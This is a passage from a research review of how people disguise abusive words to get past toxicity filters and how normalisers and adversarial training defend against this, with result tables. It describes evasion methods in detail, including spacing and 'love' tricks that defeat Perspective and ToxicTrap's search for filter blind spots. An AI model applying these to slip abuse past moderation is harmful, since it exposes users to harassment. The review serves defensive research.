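| **i** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **d** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **o** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **t** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom right corner shows that "idot" is one edit from "idiot" (insert an i). It is also one edit from "idol" (change the t) and from "dot" (delete the i), so distance alone gives no reason to prefer the insult. A corrector that always preferred it would flag people as abusive for mistyping "idol". The surrounding words would usually show which word was meant, as in "you idot" or "pop idot", but again only if the program can weigh them.

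Short words are often one character away from many other words. Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, counted 26 dictionary words within one character of "like". Swapped letters also cause trouble, because plain edit distance counts "idoit" as two edits from "idiot", though some spelling correctors count a swap as one. Ignoring letter order would make many words indistinguishable, since Bhalerao and colleagues found that 312,790 of the 466,551 words in a large English word list have the same letters as at least one other word.

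### How well normalisers have worked

Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano built a defence for Perspective that looks only for words on a list. To compile the list, they scored every word of their 24 toxic comments with Perspective and kept those that scored above 50%. A program searches each message for the listed words, allowing for look-alike characters, inserted punctuation and repeated letters, and restores the plain spelling of any it finds. Perspective then scores the repaired message.

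The researchers tested the shield on their randomly disguised comments, 24,000 at each setting. In plain spelling, all the comments had scored about 0.9 or higher. Without the shield, the average score for the disguised versions fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the mild setting and 22 at the heavy one. With the shield, the average was within 0.03 of the original score for 21 comments at the mild setting and 20 at the heavy one, and the largest shortfall was 0.26. Processing took nearly twice as long, but this includes network delays because the shield and Perspective ran as separate web services.

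The test favoured the shield because the shield's word list came from the same comments used in the test, and the researchers generated the disguises with the scheme that came with the matching program. They left swapped letters ("idoit") for future work. They also didn't run the shield on harmless comments, so the results don't show how often it would turn an innocent word into an insult.

Bitton and colleagues, who worked at Meta and the University of Waterloo, put their normaliser through a harder test. They limited it to operations on strings of characters because processing the meaning of words would have taken too much computing time, and it handled about 77 messages a second on one server processor. Besides rejoining words and replacing look-alikes, it unmasks a list of words that users often censor. The pattern for each word requires the first and last letters but allows punctuation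 in place of any others, so a pattern for "idiot" would match both "id*ot" and "i***t".

They put the normaliser in front of five hate-speech classifiers that other researchers had trained on examples written to fool such systems. The table gives the five classifiers' average scores, out of 100, on 4,120 test messages.

| Change to the message | Without normaliser | With normaliser |
| --- | --- | --- |
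| None | 74 | 74 |
| Invisible characters | 47 | 74 |
| Decorative fonts | 50 | 74 |
| Look-alikes from other alphabets | 55 | 74 |
| Punctuation inside words | 48 | 58 |
| Extra spaces | 48 | 52 |
| Leetspeak | 54 | 54 |
| Typing errors | 60 | 60 |
| Split words | 57 | 58 |
| Merged words | 72 | 72 |

The normaliser repaired all or nearly all of the damage from disguises that a lookup table can reverse exactly. It could only partly reverse inserted punctuation and spaces. The results in the last four rows hardly change because the normaliser did not try to reverse those disguises, including the ones that anyone can type on an ordinary keyboard.

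Bitton's team also asked members of a cybersecurity red team, whose job is to attack systems to test them, to write disguised hate speech. The red team could see the normaliser's code for the second half of the session. The classifiers averaged 39.5 on the resulting 98 messages without the normaliser and 41.3 with it. Bitton and colleagues say their defence is robust enough even against adversaries who adapt, but a gain of under two points is poor support for that. Many of the red team's messages used leetspeak and typing errors, which the normaliser did not handle. The paper's recommendation is more modest, which is to normalise text to undo changes to characters and retrain classifiers to handle changes of wording.

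Bhalerao's team, most of them at Facebook, also tried to deal with misspellings. They first strip out characters inserted between letters and replace look-alikes using Unicode's table. Their table also covers 38 combinations of characters that together resemble a letter, such as "()" for o. For the remaining misspellings, their program describes each word by its similarity to about 385 reference words, instead of picking a correct word. Similarity is the length of the shorter word divided by the edit distance. "Idot" would score 4 against both "idiot" and "idol", and the program keeps both scores. A small neural network, trained on 40,000 Facebook posts, turns these similarities into the list of numbers that the classifier uses. A misspelt word therefore ends up with numbers close to those of the original.

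The test used engagement bait, posts that beg for likes and shares, so it is only indirect evidence about abuse. The team disguised every word longer than two letters in one of ten ways. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random engagement-bait post above a random ordinary one (random guessing gives 0.5). FastText, in the table, is a widely used method that represents each word as numbers based on its letter sequences.

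| Classifier | Plain posts | Disguised posts | Disguised posts, two rules applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FastText | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.751 |
| FastText, half its training posts disguised | 0.786 | 0.649 | 0.750 |
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.649 |
| The team's own method | 0.704 (with rules) | not tested | 0.673 |

Disguise lowered the score of the team's method the least, but FastText with the two rules scored higher on both undisguised and disguised posts. Most of the improvement came from the rules. Training on disguised posts added little by comparison, though 5,000 posts is not many for learning ten kinds of disguise.

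### Lists that people keep by hand

Without a normaliser, a channel moderator who uses a plain word list has to add disguised spellings by hand. If each of the five letters in "idiot" can take three forms, and each of the four gaps between them may or may not contain a dot, the word has 3⁵ × 2⁴ = 3,888 spellings. Moderators don't enter them all in advance, so they add each variant after it has got past the filter.

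*Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of hate directed at disabled people on social media, found that most participants had never used word filters, and that most of those who had used them were creators with an audience. One said she was "constantly updating" hers with new variants of an ableist phrase. Another found that a ready-made filter on the streaming site Twitch hid words he didn't consider offensive. A third filtered keywords from a comment that a pornographic account kept posting, but the account continued to comment.

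Some tools let people filter comments without listing blocked words. *Promptimizer* (2025) reports on YouTube creators who tried Puffin, a program that lets them describe in ordinary language what they want filtered. One creator, whose channel covers natural disasters, set it to track commenters who push conspiracy theories, a category that no set of blocked words would define. Creators who didn't plan to keep using it mostly said they received too few comments to need it.

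Word lists are still used partly because moderators like them. *AppealMod* (2023), citing research by Jhaver and colleagues on creators' word filters, notes that moderators have resisted replacing rule-based tools with machine learning, in part because they want to keep control over what the system does. With a list, a moderator can at least find the entry that hid a comment and delete it.

### Innocent words

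In April 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, from opening accounts because its profanity filter had found a vulgar word inside the town's name. Engineers have since called this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem. That filter looked only for an exact string. Normalisers match more loosely, so they can mistake more harmless text for insults.

Undoing disguised spelling can make a filter block innocent text. In 2004 the Horniman Museum in London lost incoming email to filters that apparently matched its name as a respelling of "horny man". Four years later, a filter on the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town because it matched words by sound. Each step of a normaliser can add false matches of its own. A rule that matches anything within one edit of "idiot" also matches "idiom", and a program that deletes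 all spaces before searching will find "moron" in "the memo Ron sent". The usual remedy, also used in Whakatāne, is a list of permitted words, but it protects only the words somebody has thought to add.

Filters can lead innocent people to disguise their spelling. When Hotmail rejected the surname of Craig Cockburn, a Scottish user, the company at first advised him to spell it with a zero.

Some writers run into these errors far more often than others. To undo a disguise such as "ídíót", a normaliser may strip accents, which turns the Spanish "año" (year) into "ano" (anus). A program that maps Cyrillic letters to Latin ones turns the Russian word "сор" (litter) into "cop". The Unicode Consortium warns that its table of look-alike characters contains so many Latin and Cyrillic pairs that a naive check will flag many legitimate strings. Converting only words that mix scripts is safer, but it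 misses words written entirely in look-alikes, and some people mix scripts for good reasons. Japanese writers, for example, routinely combine three scripts and often add Latin letters.

Dialect causes problems for spelling correction. Many people pronounce "that" as "dat", and it is commonly written that way. "Dat" is two edits from "that" but only one from "rat", so a corrector that uses edit distance alone would change it to the insult.

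Both Meta studies found that normalising undisguised English text left the scores practically unchanged, so normalisation probably does little harm to the average English writer. Neither study reported separate results for people who write in dialect or mix languages, and Bitton and colleagues list multilingual text as future work. A platform can limit the harm by scoring both the original message and the normalised copy, and sending the message to a human moderator if only the copy exceeds the threshold.

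Bhalerao and colleagues also point out that some people disguise their words to escape surveillance by repressive governments. A normaliser that recovers "idiot" from "1d10t" will recover their words just as easily.

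## Training the filter on machine-made disguises

Developers can change the filter itself instead of repairing each message with a normaliser. They run a disguising program over their training messages, keep the labels, and train the filter on the altered copies until it scores "idi0t" about as high as "idiot". Researchers usually call this adversarial training, but they use the name for two procedures that differ in how the program picks each disguise.

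### The worst disguise and the average one

The stricter procedure has an exact definition, which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Adapted to text, it reads:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here x is a training message, y is its label (abusive or harmless), and θ denotes all the model's weights. S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the developers allow. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's score moves away from the right answer. For an abusive message with score s, the usual loss is −ln(s), which is close to 0 when s is close to 1.

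To apply the formula, a program first finds the permitted version of each message with the highest loss. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the average of those losses. After the adjustment, a different version may have the highest loss, so the program searches again, and the two steps alternate until training ends. Plain data augmentation skips the search and trains on altered versions drawn at random or produced by a fixed rule.

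The letter-sequence filter described earlier shows the difference between adversarial training and augmentation. It scores "you idiot" at 0.82, a loss of 0.20. Its losses on the seven disguised versions range from 0.34 for "idiiot" to 1.70 for "1d10t" and "i.d.i.o.t", with an average of 1.04. Adversarial training tries to reduce the largest of these losses, while augmentation, over many random draws, tries to reduce their average.

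Hard examples also change a model more. In logistic regression, a training step on an abusive message raises the weight of every feature in it in proportion to 1 minus the message's score. This difference is 0.29 for "you idiiot" and 0.82 for "you i.d.i.o.t", so a step on the second message raises the weights nearly three times as much. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, accordingly treat adversarial training as data augmentation with "hard" examples. They replaced words in reviews with near-synonyms. On two review datasets, a model trained this way correctly classified over 70% of the altered reviews that had fooled an ordinarily trained one.

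The search is harder in text than in images, because a program can't change a letter slightly the way it can brighten a pixel slightly. One workaround is to nudge the numbers that the model uses for each token in whichever direction raises the loss. Sperduti and Moreo point out that this adds a term to the loss rather than creating new training messages. It is fast, but the nudged numbers may not correspond to any spelling that someone could type. The other workaround is to try real spellings one after another and keep those that lower the score. This finds a strong disguise, though not necessarily the strongest.

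Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) write in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* that the full procedure takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as normal training. They describe two variants that need less. Developers can generate altered examples once, add them to the training set and train again, or train normally and switch to altered examples for the last few passes through the data. Examples generated only once exploit the old model's weaknesses, and the retrained model may have others.

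### Counting the spellings of "idiot"

Suppose a sender has two stand-ins for "i", one for "o", one for "t" and none for "d". Then "idiot" has 3 × 1 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 spellings, including the plain one. If each of the four gaps between letters can be empty or hold one of three separators, each spelling has 4⁴ = 256 versions, for a total of 9,216.

Suppose the training data contains "idiot" 1,000 times, and a program replaces each one with a random choice from the 9,216 spellings. The filter will train on about 950 different spellings, roughly a tenth of the total. If senders also chose at random, about nine in ten of their insults would use a spelling that wasn't in the training data.

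Those 950 spellings don't help a word-based model with the rest, because it keeps a separate entry for each one. But all 9,216 come from just four letter replacements and three separators. A model has to process the parts of a word to learn these seven patterns, such as that a 0 between letters usually means "o" and that dots between single letters mean nothing. Once it had learned them, it could recognise every version, and disguises of other words too.

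Bhalerao and colleagues, citing earlier work, argue that simply training on altered text does not help because there are too many possible disguises. This argument is decisive for some combinations of disguise and model but matters much less for others, so the general claim is too strong.

### Seven detectors, six attacks

Gröndahl and colleagues tested this on the seven hate-speech detectors they had rebuilt. Two read letter sequences and had learned from Wikipedia comments. The other five read whole words and had learned from tweets. The researchers altered the hateful test messages in six ways:

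- swapping two letters inside a word
- leetspeak
- adding a space inside each word
- deleting every space
- adding 10 to 50 common English words at the end
- adding 10 to 50 words typical of harmless messages at the end

As a defence, they doubled the training set by adding an altered copy of every message, hateful or not. They call this adversarial training, but their program altered the messages without using the detector, so by the formula above it is data augmentation.

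The table gives F1 scores on hateful messages for the four attacks that change spelling or spacing. In each pair, the first figure is the score under attack and the second is the score after training on the same kind of change. For swapped letters, the researchers also tried a spell-checker in place of the extra training.

| Detector and training data | Plain | Leetspeak | Swapped letters | Swapped letters, spell-checker | Spaces deleted | Spaces added |
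| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters, logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.75 → 0.71 |
| Letters, neural, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.55 → 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.71 |
| Words, logistic regression, tweets 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 → 0.48 | 0.30 → 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.18 → 0.44 |
| Words, neural A, tweets 1 | 0.43 | 0.00 → 0.33 | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.04 → 0.34 |
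| Words, neural A, tweets 2 | 0.76 | 0.09 → 0.77 | 0.27 → 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.43 → 0.66 |
| Words, neural A, tweets 3 | 0.69 | 0.03 → 0.76 | 0.23 → 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.08 → 0.63 |
| Words, neural B, tweets 2 | 0.70 | 0.19 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.42 → 0.64 |

Training restored the most performance on leetspeak, where one neural model's score fell from 0.76 to 0.09 and then returned to 0.77. But the program always made the same replacements, so "idiot" had only one leetspeak spelling, and the model saw it as often as the plain word. In effect, the model learned a second vocabulary. A sender who replaced only one of the letters would produce a spelling the model had not seen. Gröndahl's team also note that a simple program could turn the digits back into letters without any extra training.

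Swapped letters and added spaces are less predictable. The program could swap two inner letters of "idiot" in three ways, but a ten-letter word has 28 pairs of inner letters. It could split "idiot" in four places, so a message of ten five-letter words, each split once, has 4¹⁰ versions, over a million. Training still recovered most of the loss, but none of the word-based models fully regained its score on undisguised text.

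Training on altered copies did almost nothing to help the word-based models handle deleted spaces, because each copy helps a model recognise only that exact message. The researchers expected this and included the test only for completeness.

Training the letter-based detectors on messages without spaces restored their full score. A simpler remedy was to delete all spaces from both the training and the test messages, after which the detectors scored 0.72 to 0.74 however the sender had moved the spaces. Training on split words lowered their score against that attack from 0.75 to 0.71, although splitting words had not lowered their score before this training.

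The spell-checker did about as well as the extra training on three of the word-based neural models and worse on the other four detectors. The gap was widest (0.43 against 0.61) for the model with the smallest training set. The typo program was meant to get past spell-checkers, but on this evidence it only partly did.

On the whole, the letter-based detectors withstood the spelling and spacing attacks far better, and Gröndahl and colleagues conclude that reading letters is the most effective protection against their attacks. But the comparison is uneven, because longer texts give any detector more evidence. The letter-based detectors were tested only on Wikipedia comments, which averaged 84 words, and the word-based ones only on tweets, which averaged 20.

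The two attacks that add words leave the insult readable to the filter but dilute it. They cut the letter-based detectors' scores from 0.75 to about 0.5, and adversarial training brought them back to around 0.7. The same training hurt the word-based logistic regression, whose score with harmless words added fell from 0.45 to 0.30. Deleting the spaces and adding the word "love" cut every word-based detector's score to 0.01 or less, and it also worked on Google's Perspective. The paper reports no defence against that combination.

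Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues presented a smaller version of the experiment in *Evading hate-speech detection*, covering five models and three attacks. Training on altered copies of messages reduced evasion in 12 of the 15 tests. When the copies contained typos, it also slightly improved the letter-based models on plain messages.

### When the test uses a different disguise

In all these tests, the same program altered the training and test messages. A real filter has to handle disguises that its training program did not make. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) describes work in which augmentation protected a model against the kind of altered example it had trained on but not against other kinds.

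Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, measured how much protection carries over. They altered Wikipedia comments in ten ways, including symbols between letters, missing vowels, keyboard slips, respelling by sound and look-alike characters. They applied each at three strengths, changing from a fifth to four fifths of the words. Like Gröndahl's team, they made the changes at random, without using the model to choose them. The filter was RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and they scored it with AUC.

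| Training disguises | Average gain on abusive comments | Average gain on grammar labelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The one in the test | 12 points | 16 points |
| All except the one in the test | 9 points | 4 points |
| One other disguise | 7 points | 1 point |

Eger and Benz call the first row an unrealistic upper bound, since the defender would have to know the attack in advance. The second row is closer to a defender's real position. Most of the gain on abusive comments survived there, which looks encouraging. But the extra training also improved this filter on undisguised comments, so part of the gain probably has nothing to do with disguise. Much less of the gain carried over in the last column, which covers a task where the model labels words as nouns, verbs and so on.

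The averages also hide differences between types of disguise. In the grammar task, training on one disguise that removes or replaces letters mostly protected against the others of that kind. Training on scrambled letters helped mainly with scrambled letters, and only training on sound respellings helped with sound respellings. When the test put symbols between the letters of most words, training on the same disguise raised accuracy by 63 points, while training on sound respellings lowered it by 2.

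On abusive comments, a filter trained on everything except look-alike characters still gained 29 points against the heaviest look-alike disguise, but it gained nothing against words with the last letter missing.

Lee and colleagues found a similar result in Korean when the same rules disguised both the training and test text. A multilingual model trained on ordinary toxic text had an F1 score of 95, which fell to 54 on disguised text. After training on disguised text, it scored 90. HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on abusive English, reached only 72, presumably because it started with little ability in Korean.

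Training a filter on a disguise doesn't guarantee that it will recognise that disguise. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, describes training on leetspeak, look-alike characters and missing accents. The classifier still had trouble with leetspeak and look-alikes, and it scored only 0.41 on hateful messages with added spaces. Putting a normaliser in front of it raised its F1 score on leetspeak from 0.415 to 0.471, close to the 0.496 it scored on plain text. *Baszta* calls the test "a partly closed loop" because the normaliser reversed disguises that the developer's own program had applied.

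The mismatch can be even wider if one side changes letters and the other changes words. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a small language model to recognise offensive tweets, using altered examples from either DeepWordBug, which changes letters in the words that matter most to the model, or TextFooler, which replaces such words with synonyms. When they attacked the model with TextFooler, its accuracy on the altered tweets was 12% with no special training, 19% after training on letter changes and 43% after training on synonyms. The order was the same on two other datasets. Four times as many letter-altered examples brought no further gain.

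The paper's title calls DeepWordBug's letter changes "unrealistic", partly because a proofreading program caught 87% of them and only 7% of TextFooler's. Eger and Benz instead consider synonym swaps implausible on social media, since senders would need to know the training data or the model to choose them, whereas anyone can type an underscore. Their argument is stronger for harassment, because people who send abuse are known to respell words, and a filter that doesn't correct spelling gives them no reason to avoid mistakes. But Dyrmishi's team tested only whether training on respelling helps against synonym swaps, not the reverse.

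### Searching for a filter's blind spots

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, come closer to the formula, because their program, ToxicTrap, consults the filter as it goes. The version they recommend works like this:

1. It replaces each word in turn with the "unknown" symbol and records how much more harmless the filter then considers the message. This ranks the words by importance.
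2. Starting with the most important word, it tries synonyms, and also the same word with a letter inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced by a homoglyph.
3. It moves on to the next word until the filter calls the message harmless or the program reaches its limit on altered words.

An automatic check rejects versions whose meaning seems too far from the original. The program needs about 48 queries per message and access to the filter's score, which ordinary platform users do not see.

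In the paper's example, a filter scored "The village idiot" as 93% toxic. When ToxicTrap replaced "idiot" with a different insult, the score fell below 0.1%. After adversarial training, the altered phrase scored 87%.

The table shows how often ToxicTrap succeeded against three filters, before and after they trained on its output.

| Filter | Success before training | Success after training | F1 on plain messages |
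| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 99% | 60% | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| Wikipedia comments, several kinds of toxicity | 99% | 72% | 0.59 → 0.59 |
| Tweets, hateful, offensive or neither | 72% | 11% | 0.73 → 0.74 |

This is a harder test than Gröndahl's, because Bespalov and colleagues ran the search again on each retrained filter, which could reveal new weaknesses. On the Wikipedia comments the search usually found one, though this took more effort. On the first filter it needed 104 queries instead of 48 and altered 13% of the words instead of 7%.

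The researchers also trained the tweet filter on five other attacks, then tested it with ToxicTrap, which succeeded only 6% of the time. ToxicTrap had much in common with those five attacks, though the researchers present the result as protection against an unseen attack. Two of the five change letters in much the same ways, and several draw synonyms from the same source. Recall on plain tweets also fell further with this broader training, from 0.71 to 0.64.

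ToxicTrap provides less evidence about disguised spelling than its mixture of changes suggests. With synonyms alone, it succeeded against 97%, 96% and 67% of the messages, and adding letter changes raised those figures to 99%, 99% and 72%. The filters therefore mostly learned that other words can be insults too, which is useful but doesn't teach them to recognise "1d10t" as "idiot".

### Disguises that lose the insult

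A program that searches for changes that get a message past the filter can succeed by removing the abuse. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a program turning "incompetent idiots" into "capable geeks". The filter rightly let the result through, but this counted as a successful attack.

To find out how common this is, they ran 25 versions of such attacks, 20 of them variants of ToxicTrap, and collected 936,742 altered messages. They then removed duplicates, ungrammatical messages, messages that a classifier labelled unnatural, and messages that two models did not both label toxic. At each stage, people checked a random 200 of the remaining messages.

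| After removing | Examples left | Still abusive | Reads naturally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 936,742 | 89% | 80% |
| Duplicates | 475,248 | 89% | 82% |
| Bad grammar | 425,048 | 89% | 81% |
| Unnatural text | 401,782 | 88% | 85% |
| Text no longer toxic | 264,672 | 94% | 86% |

Fewer than 30% of the examples survived. About 11% of the original collection was no longer abusive, so success rates measured on unchecked examples, including ToxicTrap's, are probably somewhat too high.

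The naturalness check is an odd fit for disguised harassment because it apparently treats a common tactic of harassers as a sign that the text is unnatural. Under its guidelines, raters consider whether the writer seems to have "replaced characters on purpose to disguise the meaning". The collection also had little pure respelling to begin with. DeepWordBug, which changes only letters, supplied about 5% of the raw examples.

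Zhu and colleagues then trained two filters on the cleaned collection and, separately, on the same number of uncleaned examples. Before this training, 75% of the altered abusive messages got past the first filter, a version of DistilBERT. Afterwards 15% did, or 17% if the training examples were uncleaned. For the second filter, the open-source Detoxify, the rate fell from 54% to 23% either way. Cleaning the examples made almost no difference to training, but it matters much more for testing, where each harmless message counted as a successful attack makes a filter look worse than it is. The test messages came from the same collection of attacks as the training messages, and the researchers did not search for new attacks against the retrained filters.

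*Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations* (2022) supports the same conclusion about quality. Emmery and colleagues changed words rather than letters. One classifier identified the words that contributed most to a bullying label, and a language model suggested up to five alternatives. The researchers kept the results even when these didn't fool a classifier, because they reasoned that a real bully can't consult the moderation model. They say this is not an adversarial attack, so their defence is augmentation rather than adversarial training.

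Even these untargeted changes cut the recall of a BERT-based filter from 0.54 to an average of 0.40. After the filter was trained on word swaps suggested by BERT, its recall on text altered by other programs averaged 0.56. BERT often suggested poor swaps, such as "hate" for "like" in a sentence asking why people like someone. Yet training on these more varied, less faithful swaps protected the filter better than training on more careful ones.

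Another program used much less compute and made only random edits and simple synonym swaps. Training on its output had the familiar weakness of helping mainly against the same program's disguises. Recall rose by 0.27 on messages that program had altered, but changed by between −0.10 and +0.03 on messages altered by the other programs.

### The cost to harmless messages

Emmery and colleagues found that their best-protected filter did slightly worse on unaltered messages, with an F1 score of 0.54 against 0.56. Other studies report anything from a small improvement to a serious loss. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) describes filters trained on one altered message for every three plain ones. This lowered accuracy on plain Wikipedia comments by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. The fast method that slightly changes the model's numbers failed completely on these comments.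 On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech, adding altered messages to the training data was the best defence tested, and raised accuracy on altered messages by 45 and 59 points.

The paper's explanation is that the Wikipedia filters relied on a few parts of the network, which the new examples disrupted, while the ToxiGen filters relied on more parts. For the Wikipedia filters, switching off two attention heads (components that weigh tokens against one another) worked at least as well against altered messages and lowered accuracy on plain ones by less than a point.

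Altering only the abusive messages in the training data can also create false positives. A training step on "you i.d.i.o.t" raises the weight of every feature in the message, including the dots. If dotted letters appear only in abusive messages, the filter learns that dots are a sign of abuse and becomes more likely to flag "U.S.A." Gröndahl's team avoided this by altering harmless messages as well, whereas ToxicTrap alters only abusive ones.

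Zhu and colleagues measured the effect with harmless messages that their programs had altered until a filter wrongly flagged them. These messages, 1,575 in the Wikipedia test, are deliberately hard cases, so the error rates are a poor guide to everyday traffic. Before any extra training, the DistilBERT filter flagged 56% of them and Detoxify flagged 1.6%. After training on altered abuse alone, DistilBERT flagged 75% and Detoxify flagged 23%.

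The researchers then added altered harmless messages to the training data, repeating them until they balanced the abusive ones. False positives on the hard cases fell to 53% for the DistilBERT filter and 4% for Detoxify. The filters missed 16% and 23% of altered abuse, respectively, almost the same as before.

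## Training the filter on disguises people really use

The programs in these experiments all disguise words in ways that researchers thought up. If harassers disguise them differently, training on a program's output prepares a filter for the wrong spellings. Several teams have instead collected disguised spellings that people actually typed, and trained or tested filters on those.

### What people do to words

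In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) compared respelt words from public comments with the output of three programs that disguise words. They found that the human spellings followed no fixed rules. People hyphenated words ("de-pres-sion"), stretched them for emphasis ("diiirty"), changed a letter but kept the sound ("republikan"), and made jokes by capitalising a word inside a word ("democRATs"). Anyone can make a new spelling by repeating a letter once more, so no program can list them all.

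"DemocRATs" is an unusual case for defences that undo disguises, because its capitals add an insult instead of hiding one. Converting the text to lower case, or normalising it correctly, removes the insult before the filter scores the text, leaving only "democrats".

The problem with generated misspellings is that people may not use them. TextBugger, a widely used program that imitates typing slips and swaps in look-alike characters, turns "ignorant" into "ignorajt" and "dumb" into "dub". Le's team tested how many such spellings people really use by having each program disguise offensive words, then searching real comments for those spellings. One of the programs was their own, ANTHRO, which takes its spellings from human writing. For five very strong swear words, they counted a spelling only if at least 50 different Reddit users had typed it. For a list of over 3,000 words, they counted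 any spelling that appeared at least once in 34 million comments on news sites.

| Program | Spellings in use on Reddit | Spellings found in news comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TextBugger | 126 of 244 (51.6%) | 7.1% |
| VIPER (adds accents to letters) | 1 of 31 | 0.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 0 of 31 | 0.3% |
| ANTHRO | 266 of 323 (82.4%) | 55.7% |

ANTHRO had an advantage because it returns only spellings that somebody has typed, and its sources included Reddit posts and news comments. The other programs' figures are still poor, but 44% of ANTHRO's spellings were also missing from the 34 million news comments. Many human respellings are apparently rare or local, so a training set from one site will lack many of the spellings people use on another.

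### Looking up a word by its sound

ANTHRO starts from 18.3 million texts that Le's team chose because they were likely to contain abuse. More than two thirds are hateful comments from news sites, and the rest include tweets, Reddit posts, Wikipedia comments and search queries. ANTHRO files every distinct word under a code for its sound.

The code is a variant of Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames, in which Smith and Smyth both become S530. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with similar consonants sharing a digit. Le's team changed it to treat a symbol that looks like a letter as that letter, and added the option of keeping the first two letters instead of one, which separates more words that sound only a little alike.

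To find the respellings of "democrats", the program works like this:

1. It keeps the first two letters, DE.
2. It drops the vowels from the rest and turns m, c, r and t into 5, 2, 6 and 3, which gives the code DE5263.
3. It fetches every word filed under that code. In the researchers' miniature example, which has only two sentences, these are "democrats" and "demokRATs", because k and c share a digit.
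4. It keeps the words within a set edit distance, here one. Ignoring capitals, "demokRATs" differs only in its k, so it stays.

By the same steps "idiot" gets the code ID300, where the zeros fill empty places. "Idi0t" gets the same code, because the program treats the 0 as an o and drops it with the other vowels. "Idiom" is only one edit from "idiot", which made it a false match for a filter using edit distance alone, but its sound code, ID500, rules it out. The lookup misses some real disguises, such as "idoit", which has the right code but is two edits away, and "eediot", which begins with the wrong letters.

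Looser limits would recover these but let in more wrong words. Even strict limits let in some. Ye, Le and Lee (2023) note in *NoisyHate* that the method groups "maim" with "mam". They put ANTHRO's spellings into real toxic comments and asked crowd workers whether each one could stand in for the original word. Of the 1,707 sentences in which workers correctly located the respelt word, 1,339 (78.4%) passed. Joke capitals passed most often, at 88.8%, while workers rejected over 30% of the spellings that dropped letters or used special characters.

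ANTHRO extracted over 600,000 spellings. Le's team also showed people pairs of disguised messages, one from ANTHRO and one from TextBugger, and asked which kept the meaning better and which looked more like human writing. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, crowd workers gave ANTHRO 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for looking human, and professional annotators gave it 0.75 and 0.70. Some said they recognised its spellings from Reddit or YouTube.

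### Three normalisers against human spellings

Le's team then used the collection to attack filters, which were BERT and RoBERTa models the team had trained on three datasets covering toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. The attack searches much as ToxicTrap does, but takes its replacements from the ANTHRO table.

The table shows each attack's success rate, averaged over the three datasets, with and without three normalisers in front of the filter. One strips accents, one converts look-alike characters, and the third is NeuSpell, a neural spelling corrector.

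| Attack | BERT | BERT, three normalisers | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, three normalisers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VIPER | 7% | 11% | 100% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 2% | 44% | 2% |
| TextBugger | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
| ANTHRO | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% |

The normalisers almost completely stop attacks that rely on accents or look-alike characters, much as they did in Bitton's tests. They do little against ANTHRO, and almost nothing on RoBERTa. The RoBERTa tested is case-sensitive and the BERT isn't, which gives ANTHRO's capitalised spellings an extra way past RoBERTa. NeuSpell was trained on common misspellings and random letter changes, which are similar to what TextBugger produces. It cut TextBugger's success rate by 14.7 points and ANTHRO's by 7.5.

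Other correctors also struggle with the disguised spellings people use. Ye's team tried four on their checked sentences, and these restored between 58% (NeuSpell) and 76% (Google's search suggestions) of the words. Those figures overstate the correctors' ability, because two of the five kinds of disguise in the test change only capitals, which the researchers ignored when comparing results. On repeated letters, a common human disguise, the four restored between 29% and 70%.

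### A filter that reads only sound

Le and colleagues tested two defences that don't depend on having the attacker's dictionary. The first was adversarial training with human spellings. They extracted their own spellings from 34 million news comments, which shared no text with the attacker's sources. They then used these spellings to attack their own BERT filter and retrained it on the original messages plus an equal number of altered ones.

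The second defence replaces each word with a code for how it sounds and trains a small neural network on the codes alone, so "idiot" and "idi0t" become the same input.

They tried both defences against ANTHRO and against a mixed attack, which can use either ANTHRO's or TextBugger's variants for each word. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better for the filter.

| Filter | ANTHRO: toxic comments | ANTHRO: hate speech | ANTHRO: cyberbullying | Mixed: toxic comments | Mixed: hate speech | Mixed: cyberbullying |
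| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 72% | 82% | 71% | 82% | 97% | 88% |
| BERT, three normalisers | 65% | 65% | 60% | 85% | 79% | 84% |
| BERT, adversarially trained | 41% | 30% | 35% | 72% | 72% | 67% |
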